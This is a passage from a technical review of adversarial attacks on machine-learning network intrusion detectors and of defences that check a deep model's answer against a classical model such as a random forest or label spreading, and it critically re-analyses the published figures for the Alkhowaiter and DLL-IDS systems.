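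Apruzzese and colleagues surveyed attacks published up to March 2021 and found few that altered traffic, and many that assumed full knowledge of the detector. In one of the exceptions, Aiken and Scott-Hayward modified raw traffic knowing only some of the features, and detection fell from 99.9% to 70%. In another, Wu and colleagues trained a program to modify the packets of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. The program evaded a detector in almost 80% of cases with a few dozen queries, though Apruzzese and colleagues consider this attack less feasible because it depends on feedback.

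### Two ways to read a feature-row test

Tests on rows may overstate the danger. Grini and colleagues argue that invalid examples could lead defenders to spend money in the wrong places, and Apruzzese and colleagues worry that the number of such papers makes learned detectors look less reliable than they are. Impossible rows should also be easy to catch without a second model, because a detector could reject a flow whose numbers are inconsistent. In Zaro's data, a check of the arithmetic would have rejected no genuine flows. Rules learned from examples are riskier. In the 2021 Sheatsley study, rules learned from the training records alone rejected 1.7% of the genuine records in the test set.

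The other reading is that a row test measures the model's sensitivity. Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, call their unconstrained results "model-space vulnerability" and don't claim that each altered row could be real traffic. Pierazzi and colleagues give a good theoretical reason to care about such results. They prove that an attack on the real object can exist only if an attack on the row exists under the constraints that real objects impose. A detector that withstood every permitted change to its rows would therefore withstand every real change too. But a successful attack on a row may have no counterpart in real traffic.

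Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, trained models on unrealistic adversarial examples and tested them against realistic ones. This protected a botnet detector effectively, and the unrealistic examples took about an eighth of the time to generate. It brought little or no benefit for text and malware. They attribute the difference to whether the unrealistic changes point in the same direction as the realistic ones and are about as large. Their "realistic" botnet attack still edited rows of data, though under constraints, so the result doesn't show whether the protection holds when an attacker changes packets.

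The second reading is more useful, as long as nobody treats the success rate as a forecast. A high rate on unconstrained rows indicates a weakness that an attacker may or may not be able to exploit with real packets. A low rate is reassuring only if the test used strong attacks and allowed changes as large as those an intruder could really make.

The main tests of secondary verification on traffic also alter feature rows rather than the traffic itself. Rows that no real traffic could produce lie away from the training data, where little constrains how either the deep model or the classical model behaves. The two models may therefore disagree more often on these rows than on real altered traffic. If so, a checker that relies on their disagreement would perform better in these tests than in deployment.

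## Comparing the deep model's answer with a random forest's

The best-known form of secondary verification uses a random forest to check a deep network's answer. The logic of the check applies to any classifier, but Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System*, tested it on images, not network traffic. Their deep network sorts the small colour pictures of CIFAR-100, a standard data set, into 100 classes.

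### The immunity hypothesis

The proposal came from the observation that adversarial examples transfer between deep networks. Alkhowaiter and colleagues computed adversarial examples against ResNet-34, an image network with 34 layers, and tried them on two other deep networks, VGG16 and DenseNet. On unaltered images the three networks were between 72% and 79% accurate. On images altered with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), accuracy fell to 34% for ResNet-34, 35% for VGG16 and 36% for DenseNet. A second deep network would have been nearly useless as a checker, because it made mistakes on the same images.

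They therefore looked for a checker from a different family. They hypothesize that most classical models, such as random forests, are "immune" to these attacks. The attacks exploit the way neural networks work, chiefly the gradients that backpropagation computes, and a forest has no such gradients. In support, they report that a forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier were almost exactly as accurate on the altered images as on the originals. But those images were altered to fool ResNet-34, so the experiment measured transfer to the forest and included no attack aimed at the forest itself. The journal version also states that attackers can fool random forests in intrusion detection, a point missing from the preprint by Alkhowaiter and colleagues.

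Alkhowaiter and colleagues explain the idea with a military analogy. An army that communicates by satellite adds a radiotelegraph, which carries far less information but works on a different principle. An enemy who tampers with the satellite link cannot tamper with the telegraph by the same means, so a discrepancy between the two messages reveals the tampering. This works only if the enemy doesn't also attack the telegraph, and the tests rest on the same assumption. The attacker knows the deep network, its parameters and its training data, and knows that some detection method is in use, but not which one. They leave attackers who know about the forest to future work.

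### The mismatch rule

The deep network gives one label for each image. The forest ranks all 100 classes by probability and lists the k most likely. If the network's label is on the forest's list, the system accepts it. If not, the system flags the image as forged and returns no label.

In the paper's example, someone has altered a picture of a stop sign so that the network labels it "speed limit 70". With k = 3, the forest lists stop, roundabout and no entry. The network's label is not among them, so the system flags the image.

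The rule needs a list because forests are poor at classifying images, and a forest's single guess would disagree with the network on many ordinary pictures. The list has to include 22 classes (k = 22) to contain the right one for about 77% of the test images, and ResNet-34 does equally well with one answer. Alkhowaiter and colleagues therefore use k = 22 as one of their two main settings.

Lengthening the list can only reduce the number of flagged images, genuine or altered. At k = 1 the system catches the most adversarial examples and rejects the most genuine images. At k = 100 the list contains every class, so the system flags nothing.

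Even with k = 22, the system withholds labels from some images that the network classifies correctly. Suppose the forest's list contains the right class for 77% of the images that ResNet-34 classifies correctly. The system then flags the other 23%, and the share of all images that receive a correct label drops from about 77% to about 60%. Alkhowaiter and colleagues write that the forest doesn't affect the network's accuracy, since it only verifies. That is true of the network's own answers, but a user of the whole system would notice the missing labels.

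### Choosing k with a cost function

To choose k, Alkhowaiter and colleagues first sort the test images into three groups. Clean images are those that the network classifies correctly and that the attack fails to change. Misclassified images are those that the network gets wrong without any attack. Adversarial images are those on which the attack succeeds. The system either accepts or flags each image, which makes six outcomes, and the user attaches a gain or a cost to each. These are the paper's example weights for a self-driving car:

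| Group | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | gain 0.3 (a) | cost 0.1 (d) |
| Misclassified | cost 0.3 (e) | gain 0.1 (b) |
| Adversarial | cost 0.8 (f) | gain 0.5 (c) |

The heaviest weight is on accepting an adversarial image, because a car that takes a stop sign for a right-turn-only sign may crash. Alkhowaiter and colleagues consider ordinary mistakes less dangerous, since many are absurd enough to notice, such as a stop sign labelled as a red balloon. The total cost for a given k is

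f(k) = C_d·N_d + C_e·N_e + C_f·N_f − C_a·N_a − C_b·N_b − C_c·N_c

where each N counts how often an outcome occurs and each C is its weight. The procedure computes f for every k from 1 to 100 and keeps the k with the lowest total.

A made-up test of 100 images, with 40 clean, 20 misclassified and 40 adversarial, shows how the weights work. The last row uses the paper's weights for a face-recognition system that checks employees' attendance, where accepting a clean image is weighted 0.7 and catching an adversarial one is weighted 0.2.

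| | k = 1 | k = 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images accepted (of 40) | 10 | 32 |
| Misclassified images flagged (of 20) | 18 | 12 |
| Adversarial images flagged (of 40) | 39 | 30 |
| Total cost, driving weights | −19.9 | −14.6 |
| Total cost, attendance weights | −9.4 | −26.4 |

The best k is 1 under the driving weights and 22 under the attendance weights. At k = 1, though, the car gets no label for three quarters of the genuine signs that the network had read correctly. This k is still best for driving because flagging a clean image instead of accepting it lowers the score by 0.4 (a penalty of 0.1 plus the lost gain of 0.3), while flagging an adversarial image instead of accepting it raises the score by 1.3. Catching one more adversarial image therefore makes up for rejecting three clean ones.

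Only these combined weights affect the choice of k, since the number of images in each group is fixed. For the same reason, a mistake in the published pseudocode is harmless. It counts each image under the other two groups as well as its own, which adds the same amount to the total for every k.

The choice depends on the mix of images in the test. A test of mostly adversarial images favours a short list, but most signs a car passes are genuine.

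### The reported scores

ResNet-34 classified 77.47% of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Alkhowaiter and colleagues attacked it with FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent (PGD), then measured how well the mismatch rule separated adversarial from clean images. They compared it with four detectors that examine activity inside the deep network:

- DkNN checks whether the training images closest to the input, as the network represents them, belong to the class that the network chose.
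- LID measures how the input's neighbours fill the space around it.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the network's internal activity is from what is typical of each class.
- NNIF checks whether the training images that most influenced the network's answer are also among the input's nearest neighbours.

The scores are AUCs multiplied by 100:

| Attack | DkNN | LID | Mahalanobis | NNIF | Forest, k = 1 | Forest, k = 22 |
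|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 93.65 | 80.68 | 83.90 | 87.23 | 86.62 | 94.17 |
| DeepFool | 76.71 | 52.25 | 62.05 | 84.20 | 97.57 | 74.17 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 93.77 | 67.84 | 71.60 | 94.58 | 98.21 | 83.50 |
| PGD | 73.78 | 72.25 | 72.46 | 83.09 | 96.49 | 86.04 |

With k = 1, the forest outperforms all four other methods on three attacks but does worse than DkNN and NNIF on FGSM. With k = 22, it is best on FGSM and PGD, but DkNN and NNIF do better on the other two. No single k is best against every attack, and a defender has to choose k before knowing which attack will come.

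The journal version adds a test on ViT-B_16, a transformer network that classifies 92.58% of the images correctly. Under FGSM, the check scored 78.90 at k = 1 and 89.49 at k = 40. A better deep network needs a longer list because it correctly classifies more of the images that the forest cannot.

### How many clean images were left

The clean group contains only images on which the attack failed, so a more successful attack leaves fewer clean images. The journal version, like the preprint, gives each attack's success rate but doesn't state whether that rate is out of all 10,000 test images or only the 7,747 or so that ResNet-34 had classified correctly. The table gives the number of clean images for both cases.

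| Attack | Reported success | Clean images left | Reported accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 65.75% | 2,653 to 3,425 | 34.25% |
| DeepFool | 99.92% | 6 to 8 | 25.78% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 98.64% | 105 to 136 | 25.77% |
| PGD | 98.83% | 91 to 117 | 22.58% |

The lower counts assume that the ratio covers only the correctly classified images. The higher counts assume that it covers the whole test set and that the images ResNet-34 already got wrong count as successes. In both cases, the DeepFool score of 97.57 depends on fewer than ten clean images, and one more false alarm would have lowered it by at least six points.

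The last column casts doubt on these counts. For FGSM, the success ratio and the remaining accuracy add up to exactly 100%, as they should if both cover the whole test set. For the other three attacks, the sums are far from 100%. If DeepFool had succeeded on 99.92% of the images, ResNet-34 could not still have classified 25.78% correctly. If the accuracies are right, each clean group had between 2,200 and 2,600 images.

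The cost function's values of k suggest that the groups were tiny. Under DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD, it gave k = 1 for all four of the paper's example applications, including the attendance system, whose weights strongly reward accepting clean images. That makes sense if there were hardly any clean images to accept, because with thousands of them, weights like these should have favoured a longer list. Alkhowaiter and colleagues attribute the constant k = 1 partly to attack success rates that they call unrealistic. Using the unaltered versions of all the correctly classified images as the clean group would have avoided the problem.

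### A forest that would have to be too good

The scores at k = 1 have a second problem. For any fixed k, the mismatch rule gives a yes-or-no answer. *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor* (Muschelli, 2019) shows that most software, including the Python library scikit-learn, computes the AUC of such a detector as the plain average of two rates. Here these are the share of adversarial images flagged and the share of clean images accepted, so the AUC equals balanced accuracy.

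At k = 1, the system accepts a clean image only if the forest's first guess matches the network's label. The network labelled all of these clean images correctly, so the share accepted equals the forest's accuracy on them. An AUC of 97.57 in the DeepFool test would require the forest to be right on at least 95% of the clean images, even if the system had flagged every adversarial image. The same calculation gives minimums of 96% for Carlini-Wagner, 93% for PGD and 73% for FGSM.

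This forest needs 22 guesses to reach 77% on the whole test set. Other published results also suggest that its first guess is usually wrong. In *Deep Forest* (2017), a plain random forest classified 50.17% of images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, while a ResNet reached 93.57%. A forest should get far fewer first guesses right with 100 classes. Xu, Kinfu and colleagues (2021) found in *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests* that forests did well on images when there were few training examples, but deep networks did better when there were more.

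The images that survive an attack may be unusually easy, which would help the forest. Luck might also have helped in the DeepFool test, which had only six to eight clean images. But luck cannot explain the Carlini-Wagner score, which would correspond to at most four mistakes on more than a hundred images.

The reported accuracies under FGSM don't fit the AUC scores either. A longer list can only accept more images, so the two FGSM scores imply that at every k from 1 to 22 the system accepted at least 73% of the clean images and flagged at least 88% of the adversarial ones. Its accuracy on both groups together must then be at least 73%, but Alkhowaiter and colleagues report 60% to 63% when they leave out the misclassified images, apparently for k between 1 and 14. If they left those images out of the correct decisions but kept them in the total, the minimum falls to about 63%, and the reported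 figures are still slightly too low.

The scores for DeepFool, Carlini-Wagner and PGD may mostly reflect the share of adversarial images flagged. At k = 1, almost any forest flags a high share, because with 100 classes its wrong guess seldom matches the network's wrong label. A forest that guessed at random would flag 99% of adversarial images, but it would also flag 99% of clean ones, so its true AUC would be 50. The three scores also fall when k rises from 1 to 22, as the share of flagged images must. This explanation is a guess, and the FGSM scores don't follow the same pattern.

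### Scores from another experiment

The scores for the rival methods probably come from a different experiment. All sixteen match, to the second decimal place, those that *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors* (Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes, 2019) reported for its own ResNet-34. That network was less accurate (67.99%) than the one in the forest experiment, and FGSM fooled it 95.26% of the time, against 65.75%. Cohen and colleagues also used every test image that the network classified correctly before any attack, about 6,800, as their clean group.

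The matching scores are for versions of the rival detectors that use only the network's last hidden layer. When Cohen and colleagues used all the layers for NNIF, its score rose to 99.96 on FGSM and 96.60 on PGD. The forest's score at k = 1 is lower on both attacks, but higher on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. The claim to outperform the best existing detectors thus depends on comparing scores from different networks and different clean groups, and on using weaker versions of some rivals.

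The forest does have the advantage of needing no adversarial examples for training, which matters to a defender who cannot predict the next attack. The four other methods all train a small classifier on known adversarial examples, and in the main comparison those examples came from the attack being tested. When Cohen and colleagues trained the all-layer NNIF on FGSM alone, its score on PGD dropped from 96.60 to 85.79.

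Choosing k, however, does use them. The cost function is computed on the test images themselves, once for each attack, with the three groups already known. Under FGSM this gave k = 1, 3, 5 or 14, depending on the application, and Alkhowaiter and colleagues then reported accuracy on the same images. Overfitting is probably slight, because k is a single whole number and most of the test sets are large. The more serious problem is that the procedure adjusts k to an attack the defender would not yet have seen. Cohen and colleagues tuned their detectors on 1,000 separate validation images, but they also tuned them separately for each attack.

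### With two classes, only k = 1 is left

A basic intrusion detector has two classes, benign and malicious, so k = 1 is the only useful setting. With k = 2, the forest's list contains both classes, so the deep model's label is always on it and the system never flags anything. With k = 1, the list contains only the forest's own answer, so the system flags a flow whenever the two models disagree.

The operator still has some control, because the forest has its own threshold. For example, the operator can decide whether 30% of the trees voting "malicious" is enough to contradict a "benign" label from the deep model. Lowering the threshold catches more altered flows but also flags more benign ones, much as a smaller k does with images.

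A forest's mistakes do much more harm when there are only two classes. With 100 classes, the forest can expose an altered image without recognising it, because nearly any wrong guess will contradict the network's label. But when the deep model labels an altered malicious flow "benign", the forest exposes it only by answering "malicious". The share of these flows that the rule flags is therefore exactly the forest's recall on them, and the image scores at k = 1 are almost no help in predicting it.

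However, forests are much better suited to flow features than to images. A forest as accurate as Raj and colleagues' would rarely contradict a correct deep model and would not need a list to make up for its weakness.

An operator must also decide what to do when the models disagree. If the deep model labels a flow malicious and the forest labels it benign, there is already an alert. If the labels are reversed, the operator can raise one. The combined detector then raises an alert whenever either model labels a flow malicious, so it produces the false alarms of both. If the deep model wrongly flags 2% of benign flows and the forest 1%, the combined rate is between 2% and 3%, depending on how much their errors overlap.

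Detectors that also classify the type of intrusion, like the twelve-class models of Raj and colleagues, could still use a list of several classes. But the rule would then also flag flows that both models classify as malicious whenever the deep model's predicted type is missing from the forest's list.

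## Sending suspect traffic to a classical model for the decision

When a mismatch rule flags a flow, the operator learns that two models disagree but not which one is right. DLL-IDS, a design built for network traffic, gives a classical model the final decision on suspicious flows. Yuan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Framework to Enhance the Adversarial Robustness*, describe four steps for each flow:

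1. A deep model classifies the flow as benign or malicious.
2. The system records the deep model's activations, which are the outputs of the neurons in each hidden layer, and reduces each layer's activations to a single number.
3. A support vector machine uses these numbers to judge whether the flow is an adversarial example.
4. If it judges that the flow is adversarial, a classical method called label spreading classifies the flow again from its features, and this label replaces the deep model's. Otherwise the deep model's label stands.

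The forest in the mismatch rule processes every input, whereas label spreading processes only the flows that the detector in step 3 flags, so it cannot correct a mistake on a flow that the detector misses.

### Two verdicts on each flow

DLL-IDS reports both whether a flow is adversarial and whether it is malicious. An image system often needs only the first result, because it can discard a tampered image. A network intrusion detector usually works on a copy of the traffic, so discarding the copy doesn't stop the original, and the operator still needs to know whether the flow can do harm.

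Yuan and colleagues also consider an attacker who alters harmless traffic so that the detector labels it malicious. Enough of it would overwhelm the operator with false alarms, which staff might have to check by hand. A defence that treats every adversarial example as malicious, as Yuan and colleagues say the earlier system MANDA does, would raise the false alarms this attacker wants. With two verdicts, the system can report that someone has altered a flow without raising an intrusion alarm. This works only if the classical model recognises the altered flow as benign.

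### The dimension around a flow

The detector relies on local intrinsic dimensionality, which one of the rival detectors in the CIFAR-100 comparison also uses. *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) defines the intrinsic dimensionality of a data set as the smallest number of variables that can represent it. For example, each point on a bent wire has three coordinates in space, but its distance along the wire is enough to locate it, so the intrinsic dimensionality is one. Local intrinsic dimensionality describes the data around a single point in the same way.

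Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, who used the measure to detect adversarial images, explain it through the volume of a ball. In m dimensions, the volume grows in proportion to the radius raised to the power m. Doubling the radius therefore takes in twice as many points along a wire, four times as many on a flat sheet and eight times as many in a room. Given two radii, r₁ and r₂, and the volumes V₁ and V₂, the dimension is

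m = ln(V₂ / V₁) / ln(r₂ / r₁)

For data, the formula uses F(r), the probability that another data point lies within distance r, in place of the volume. As the two radii approach each other, the formula becomes r · F′(r) / F(r), where F′ is the rate at which F grows. The local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of this expression as r shrinks to zero.

Nobody knows F exactly, so the detector estimates the dimension from the distances to the k nearest neighbours:

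LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

Here rᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, and rₖ is the distance to the farthest of the k. If k is 4 and the distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, the logarithms average −0.72 and the estimate is 1.4. If the distances are 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0, the average is −0.095 and the estimate is 10.5. Neighbours at about the same distance produce a high estimate because most of the volume of a high-dimensional ball is close to its surface.

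Ma and colleagues expect adversarial examples to have higher estimated dimensions because most attacks can change every coordinate, and so tend to push an input off the thin region that real data occupy. Its nearest neighbours then come from several parts of the data and spread out in more directions. In their illustration, a normal point and an adversarial one have the same number of neighbours within a fixed distance and the same average distance to them, but the estimated dimension is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

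DLL-IDS makes one estimate per hidden layer, with k = 10, using the distances between the flow's activations and those of a small batch of unaltered flows. This is much quicker than searching the whole training set. Ma and colleagues found batches of 100 images sufficient, although single estimates from so few points are unstable.

Yuan and colleagues train the detector by attacking each batch of unaltered flows, computing the estimates for both versions, and fitting a classifier to tell them apart. Ma and colleagues also trained on inputs with random noise, so that the detector would not mistake noise for an attack. The published DLL-IDS procedure omits this step, so harmless irregularities in traffic may trigger its detector more often.

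Yuan and colleagues compared four classifiers for this job. Bernoulli naive Bayes, which reduces each input to yes or no and treats the inputs as independent, caught at least 98% of the adversarial examples from every attack. But it recognised only 5.1% of unaltered flows as unaltered, too few to be useful. A decision tree and a support vector machine performed about equally well, and Yuan and colleagues chose the support vector machine.

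### Label spreading

Label spreading gives a flow the label that prevails among similar flows. It treats the flows with known labels and the new, unlabelled flow as points in a network and works as follows:

1. Compute a similarity for each pair of flows, w = exp(−d² / 2σ²), where d is the distance between them and σ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance.
2. Add up each flow's similarities to all the others.
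3. Divide each similarity by the square roots of the two flows' totals, so that flows in crowded regions don't dominate. Call the resulting table of scaled similarities S.
4. Update the labels repeatedly with Y(new) = α·S·Y(old) + (1 − α)·Y(start) until they stop changing. Y holds each flow's score for each class, and α sets how much weight the neighbours get against the starting labels.

Suppose σ is 1 and a malicious flow is at distance 1 from two known malicious flows and distance 2 from a benign one. Ignoring the scaling, the malicious neighbours contribute 0.61 each and the benign one 0.14. If an attacker shifts the flow to distances of 1.2 and 1.8, the malicious neighbours together still outweigh the benign one by about five to one. The shift might move the flow across the deep model's decision boundary, but it barely changes which flows are nearby.

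Yuan and colleagues give this as the reason label spreading is robust, provided that the perturbation is small enough. They support it with a two-dimensional t-SNE map in which altered malicious flows lie near unaltered malicious ones. The map covers only one attack at a 10% budget, and t-SNE doesn't preserve distances faithfully. Requiring small perturbations is also a serious limitation, since intruders don't have to keep their changes small.

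### The deep model under attack

Yuan and colleagues tested the system on NSL-KDD and CSE-CIC-IDS2018. For NSL-KDD they used 120,000 training records, 25,000 test records and a feed-forward network with five hidden layers. They chose five because accuracy peaked at that depth, but given elShehaby and Matrawy's later results on depth, the choice may have made the deep model easier to attack. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018 they arranged 78 features in a 9 × 9 grid, padded with zeros, and trained a convolutional network on 1.5 million flows. They used another 300,000 flows for testing.

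They attacked both networks with four white-box methods: FGSM, DeepFool, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the FGSM step in smaller increments. On NSL-KDD the attacks could alter 35 of the 41 features, but not fixed properties such as the protocol. The main tests limited each change to 20% of the original data.

At a 10% budget, the Carlini-Wagner attack cut the NSL-KDD network's accuracy from 94.3% to 18.9%, while FGSM cut it to 74.5%. The convolutional network was more fragile, falling from 99.3% to 28.6% under FGSM and to 17.3% under Carlini-Wagner.

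### Choosing the classical model

For NSL-KDD, Yuan and colleagues tried the adversarial examples on six classical models. The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Unaltered | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.5 | 80.2 | 69.2 | 38.8 | 30.0 |
| Bernoulli naive Bayes | 87.2 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 67.0 | 83.1 |
| Support vector machine | 89.4 | 85.1 | 61.3 | 43.3 | 38.9 |
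| Decision tree | 85.0 | 62.1 | 57.3 | 68.2 | 60.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 95.7 | 88.0 | 82.4 | 64.4 | 56.9 |
| Label spreading | 94.3 | 88.9 | 82.5 | 74.7 | 77.8 |

Label spreading has the best average over the four attacks, 81.0%, followed by naive Bayes with 77.6%. Logistic regression and the support vector machine were wrong on more than half of the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples, so either one would have failed as a checker along with the deep model. The table therefore contradicts the general claim that adversarial examples transfer poorly from deep to classical models.

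The FGSM figures make every model look better than it is. If these examples had the 10% budget of the later tests, about three quarters of them did not fool the deep model. The DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner columns are more informative.

Nearest neighbours and label spreading both classify a flow by the flows around it, yet they differ by 21 points under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the scaling in step 3 causes this difference, because label propagation, a similar algorithm, did worse in their tests. They publish no figures for label propagation.

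They didn't try a random forest, but Alatawi did, and transferred adversarial examples cut its recall from 97% to 65%. The 65% covers both altered and unaltered malicious flows. The forest caught nearly all the unaltered ones, so it must have missed far more than 35% of the altered ones. Alatawi didn't test label spreading.

Yuan and colleagues selected label spreading using the same kinds of adversarial examples they later used to test the whole system, and they mention no separate data for the choice. With only six candidates, the resulting bias is probably modest.

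### How often the detector notices

On unaltered flows, the detector was right 96.9% of the time for NSL-KDD and 96.3% for CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The next table gives the percentage of adversarial examples it flagged.

| Data set and budget | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, 5% | 83.3 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 72.8 |
| NSL-KDD, 10% | 88.1 | 82.9 | 95.1 | 78.1 |
| NSL-KDD, 20% | 90.1 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 83.4 |
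| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 5% | 87.1 | 94.5 | 82.6 | 91.3 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 10% | 95.0 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 98.4 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 20% | 74.4 | 79.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that larger changes are easier to detect. This holds on NSL-KDD, but on the other data set the detection rate drops for three of the four attacks when the budget goes from 10% to 20%. They also tested a rival detector, which adds random noise to an input and checks whether the deep model's answer changes. It did better than their detector in only three of the 24 combinations in the table.

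In their comparison of classifiers for the detector, Yuan and colleagues report that it recognizes 89.0% of unaltered NSL-KDD flows as unaltered, instead of 96.9%, and they don't explain the difference. Even at 96.9%, the detector wrongly calls 3.1% of unaltered flows adversarial. If 100 flows in a million were altered, it would flag about 31,000 unaltered flows and fewer than 100 altered ones. Nearly all the flagged flows would therefore be unaltered, although most of them would still be classified correctly as malicious or benign.

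### The whole system

For the final comparison, Yuan and colleagues drew 2,000 flows for each attack, altered within a 10% budget, and 2,000 unaltered ones. They report accuracy, precision and recall, and these three figures determine the false positive rate. With A for accuracy, P for precision and R for recall, the share of malicious flows in the sample is

p = (1 − A) / (1 − 2R + R/P)

and the false positive rate is p·R·(1/P − 1) / (1 − p). Each cell below gives the figure for the deep model alone and then for DLL-IDS, in per cent. The last column is calculated with these formulas.

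| Inputs | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD, unaltered | 92.1 → 91.8 | 99.3 → 99.5 | 17 → 18 |
| FGSM | 75.7 → 90.2 | 71.8 → 95.6 | 18 → 19 |
| BIM | 67.3 → 86.2 | 59.2 → 89.2 | 19 → 17 |
| DeepFool | 32.3 → 72.2 | 41.0 → 98.4 | 82 → 72 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.9 → 71.7 | 16.5 → 67.3 | 80 → 20 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, unaltered | 98.5 → 98.1 | 97.4 → 96.7 | 0 → 0 |
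| FGSM | 32.0 → 95.0 | 40.2 → 94.4 | 73 → 4 |
| BIM | 22.5 → 88.5 | 28.5 → 91.6 | 83 → 15 |
| DeepFool | 18.5 → 71.5 | 30.6 → 92.9 | 91 → 39 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.1 → 63.7 | 17.2 → 73.5 | 83 → 45 |

Under the Carlini-Wagner attack on NSL-KDD, the system catches about two thirds of the altered malicious flows, compared with one sixth for the deep model alone. The system's accuracy on clean traffic is less than half a percentage point below the deep model's.

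The defence helps much less against the second kind of attacker, who alters harmless traffic to cause false alarms. Under DeepFool on NSL-KDD, DLL-IDS still labels about 72% of the altered benign flows malicious. The high recall in that row is therefore less impressive, because the system labels most flows malicious. Even on unaltered NSL-KDD traffic, the false positive rate is 17% to 18% with or without the defence, so the deep model was a poor detector before any attack. At that rate, an operator with a million benign flows a day would get 170,000 to 180,000 false alerts.

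The formula for p also gives inconsistent shares of malicious flows for FGSM on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, 62% for the DLL-IDS figures but only 38% for the deep model's. Apparently the two systems didn't classify the same flows, or one of the rows contains an error. The deep model's accuracy in the larger test was similar, 28.6% against 32.0%, so the difference in mix can hardly explain a rise to 95.0%. But small differences between rows mean little.

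### A thousand altered flows

If an attacker alters 1,000 NSL-KDD flows, some malicious and some benign, with the Carlini-Wagner method at a 10% budget, a rough estimate from the published rates is that the deep model classifies about 179 of them correctly.

The detector flags 781 of 1,000 flows and passes them to label spreading, which classifies 77.8% of them correctly, or about 608. The other 219 keep the deep model's label. If the deep model is right as often on these as on the rest, it adds another 39 correct answers. The total is then 647, or about 65%, compared with the 71.7% that Yuan and colleagues measured.

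The estimate is low, probably because the detector doesn't miss flows at random. Some altered flows fail to fool the deep model, and those may look less unusual in its hidden layers. If most of the 179 flows that the deep model gets right are among the 219 that the detector misses, the total could be as high as 787. The calculation also assumes that label spreading's published rates apply at a 10% budget, which Yuan and colleagues don't state.

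The same calculation for the other inputs gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Inputs | Deep model alone | Label spreading alone | DLL-IDS, estimated | DLL-IDS, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 92.1 | 94.3 | 92.2 | 91.8 |
| FGSM | 75.7 | 88.9 | 87.3 | 90.2 |
| BIM | 67.3 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 86.2 |
| DeepFool | 32.3 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 72.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 17.9 | 77.8 | 64.7 | 71.7 |

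Label spreading alone does better than the whole system, DLL-IDS, on unaltered flows and under the DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner attacks. It averages 81.0% over the four attacks, against 80.1% for DLL-IDS. The samples may differ, so this doesn't prove that the deep model and the detector are useless, but there is no sign that keeping them improves accuracy on NSL-KDD.

One better argument for the full design is that the deep model may be clearly more accurate than label spreading on other data. It reached 98.5% on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but Yuan and colleagues publish no figures for label spreading alone on that dataset, so their results don't allow a comparison.

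Consulting label spreading for only 3% of unaltered traffic could also save a lot of computation. Label spreading compares every pair of flows, and with all 120,000 NSL-KDD training records, its similarity table would have 14.4 billion entries. Yuan and colleagues claim low resource consumption but report no running times, and the detector itself has to search for neighbours in every hidden layer for every flow.

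### Limits of the tests

For NSL-KDD, Yuan and colleagues publish results only for denial-of-service traffic, which tries to overwhelm a service. They write that the defence does about as well on the other three categories. For CSE-CIC-IDS2018 they also concentrate on distributed denial of service, where many machines flood a service at once. Floods were hard to disguise in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, so they may be easier to defend against. A classifier that looks at nearby flows should do well on them, since a flood consists of many similar flows.

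The detector was also trained on adversarial examples, and the paper doesn't show how it performs on kinds of attack missing from its training data. Results on images are mixed. On CIFAR-10, a detector that Ma and colleagues trained only on FGSM examples reached AUCs between 0.82 and 0.93 on FGSM and four other attacks.

Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, tested the same kind of detector on adversarial images computed against a different network. In one test on handwritten digits, the altered images fooled the target network about 98% of the time, and the detector caught only 31% of them, even though it was trained on the same attack at the same strength. Training on a mixture of strengths made the detector worse, and it caught less than 45% of examples under every attack. An intruder without access to the deep model who works from a surrogate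 might therefore be harder to detect than the white-box attacker in the DLL-IDS tests.

In all of these tests on traffic, the attacker targets only the deep model, not the detector or label spreading, so the high accuracies apply to an attacker who doesn't know that either exists. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) gives the lack of a vulnerability measure for each layer as the system's main limitation, but the lack of attacks on the detector and label spreading seems a more serious gap. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already judged the dimensionality measure "not adequate as a defense" for images, and Yuan and colleagues reply, without testing it, that their smaller network makes the measure more reliable.

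## Other defences that combine detectors

DLL-IDS combines a deep model, a detector of altered flows and a classical model. Other defences use fewer parts or arrange them differently. They differ most in the second model's input, which may be the flow's features or the deep model's intermediate results.

### A random forest that reads activations

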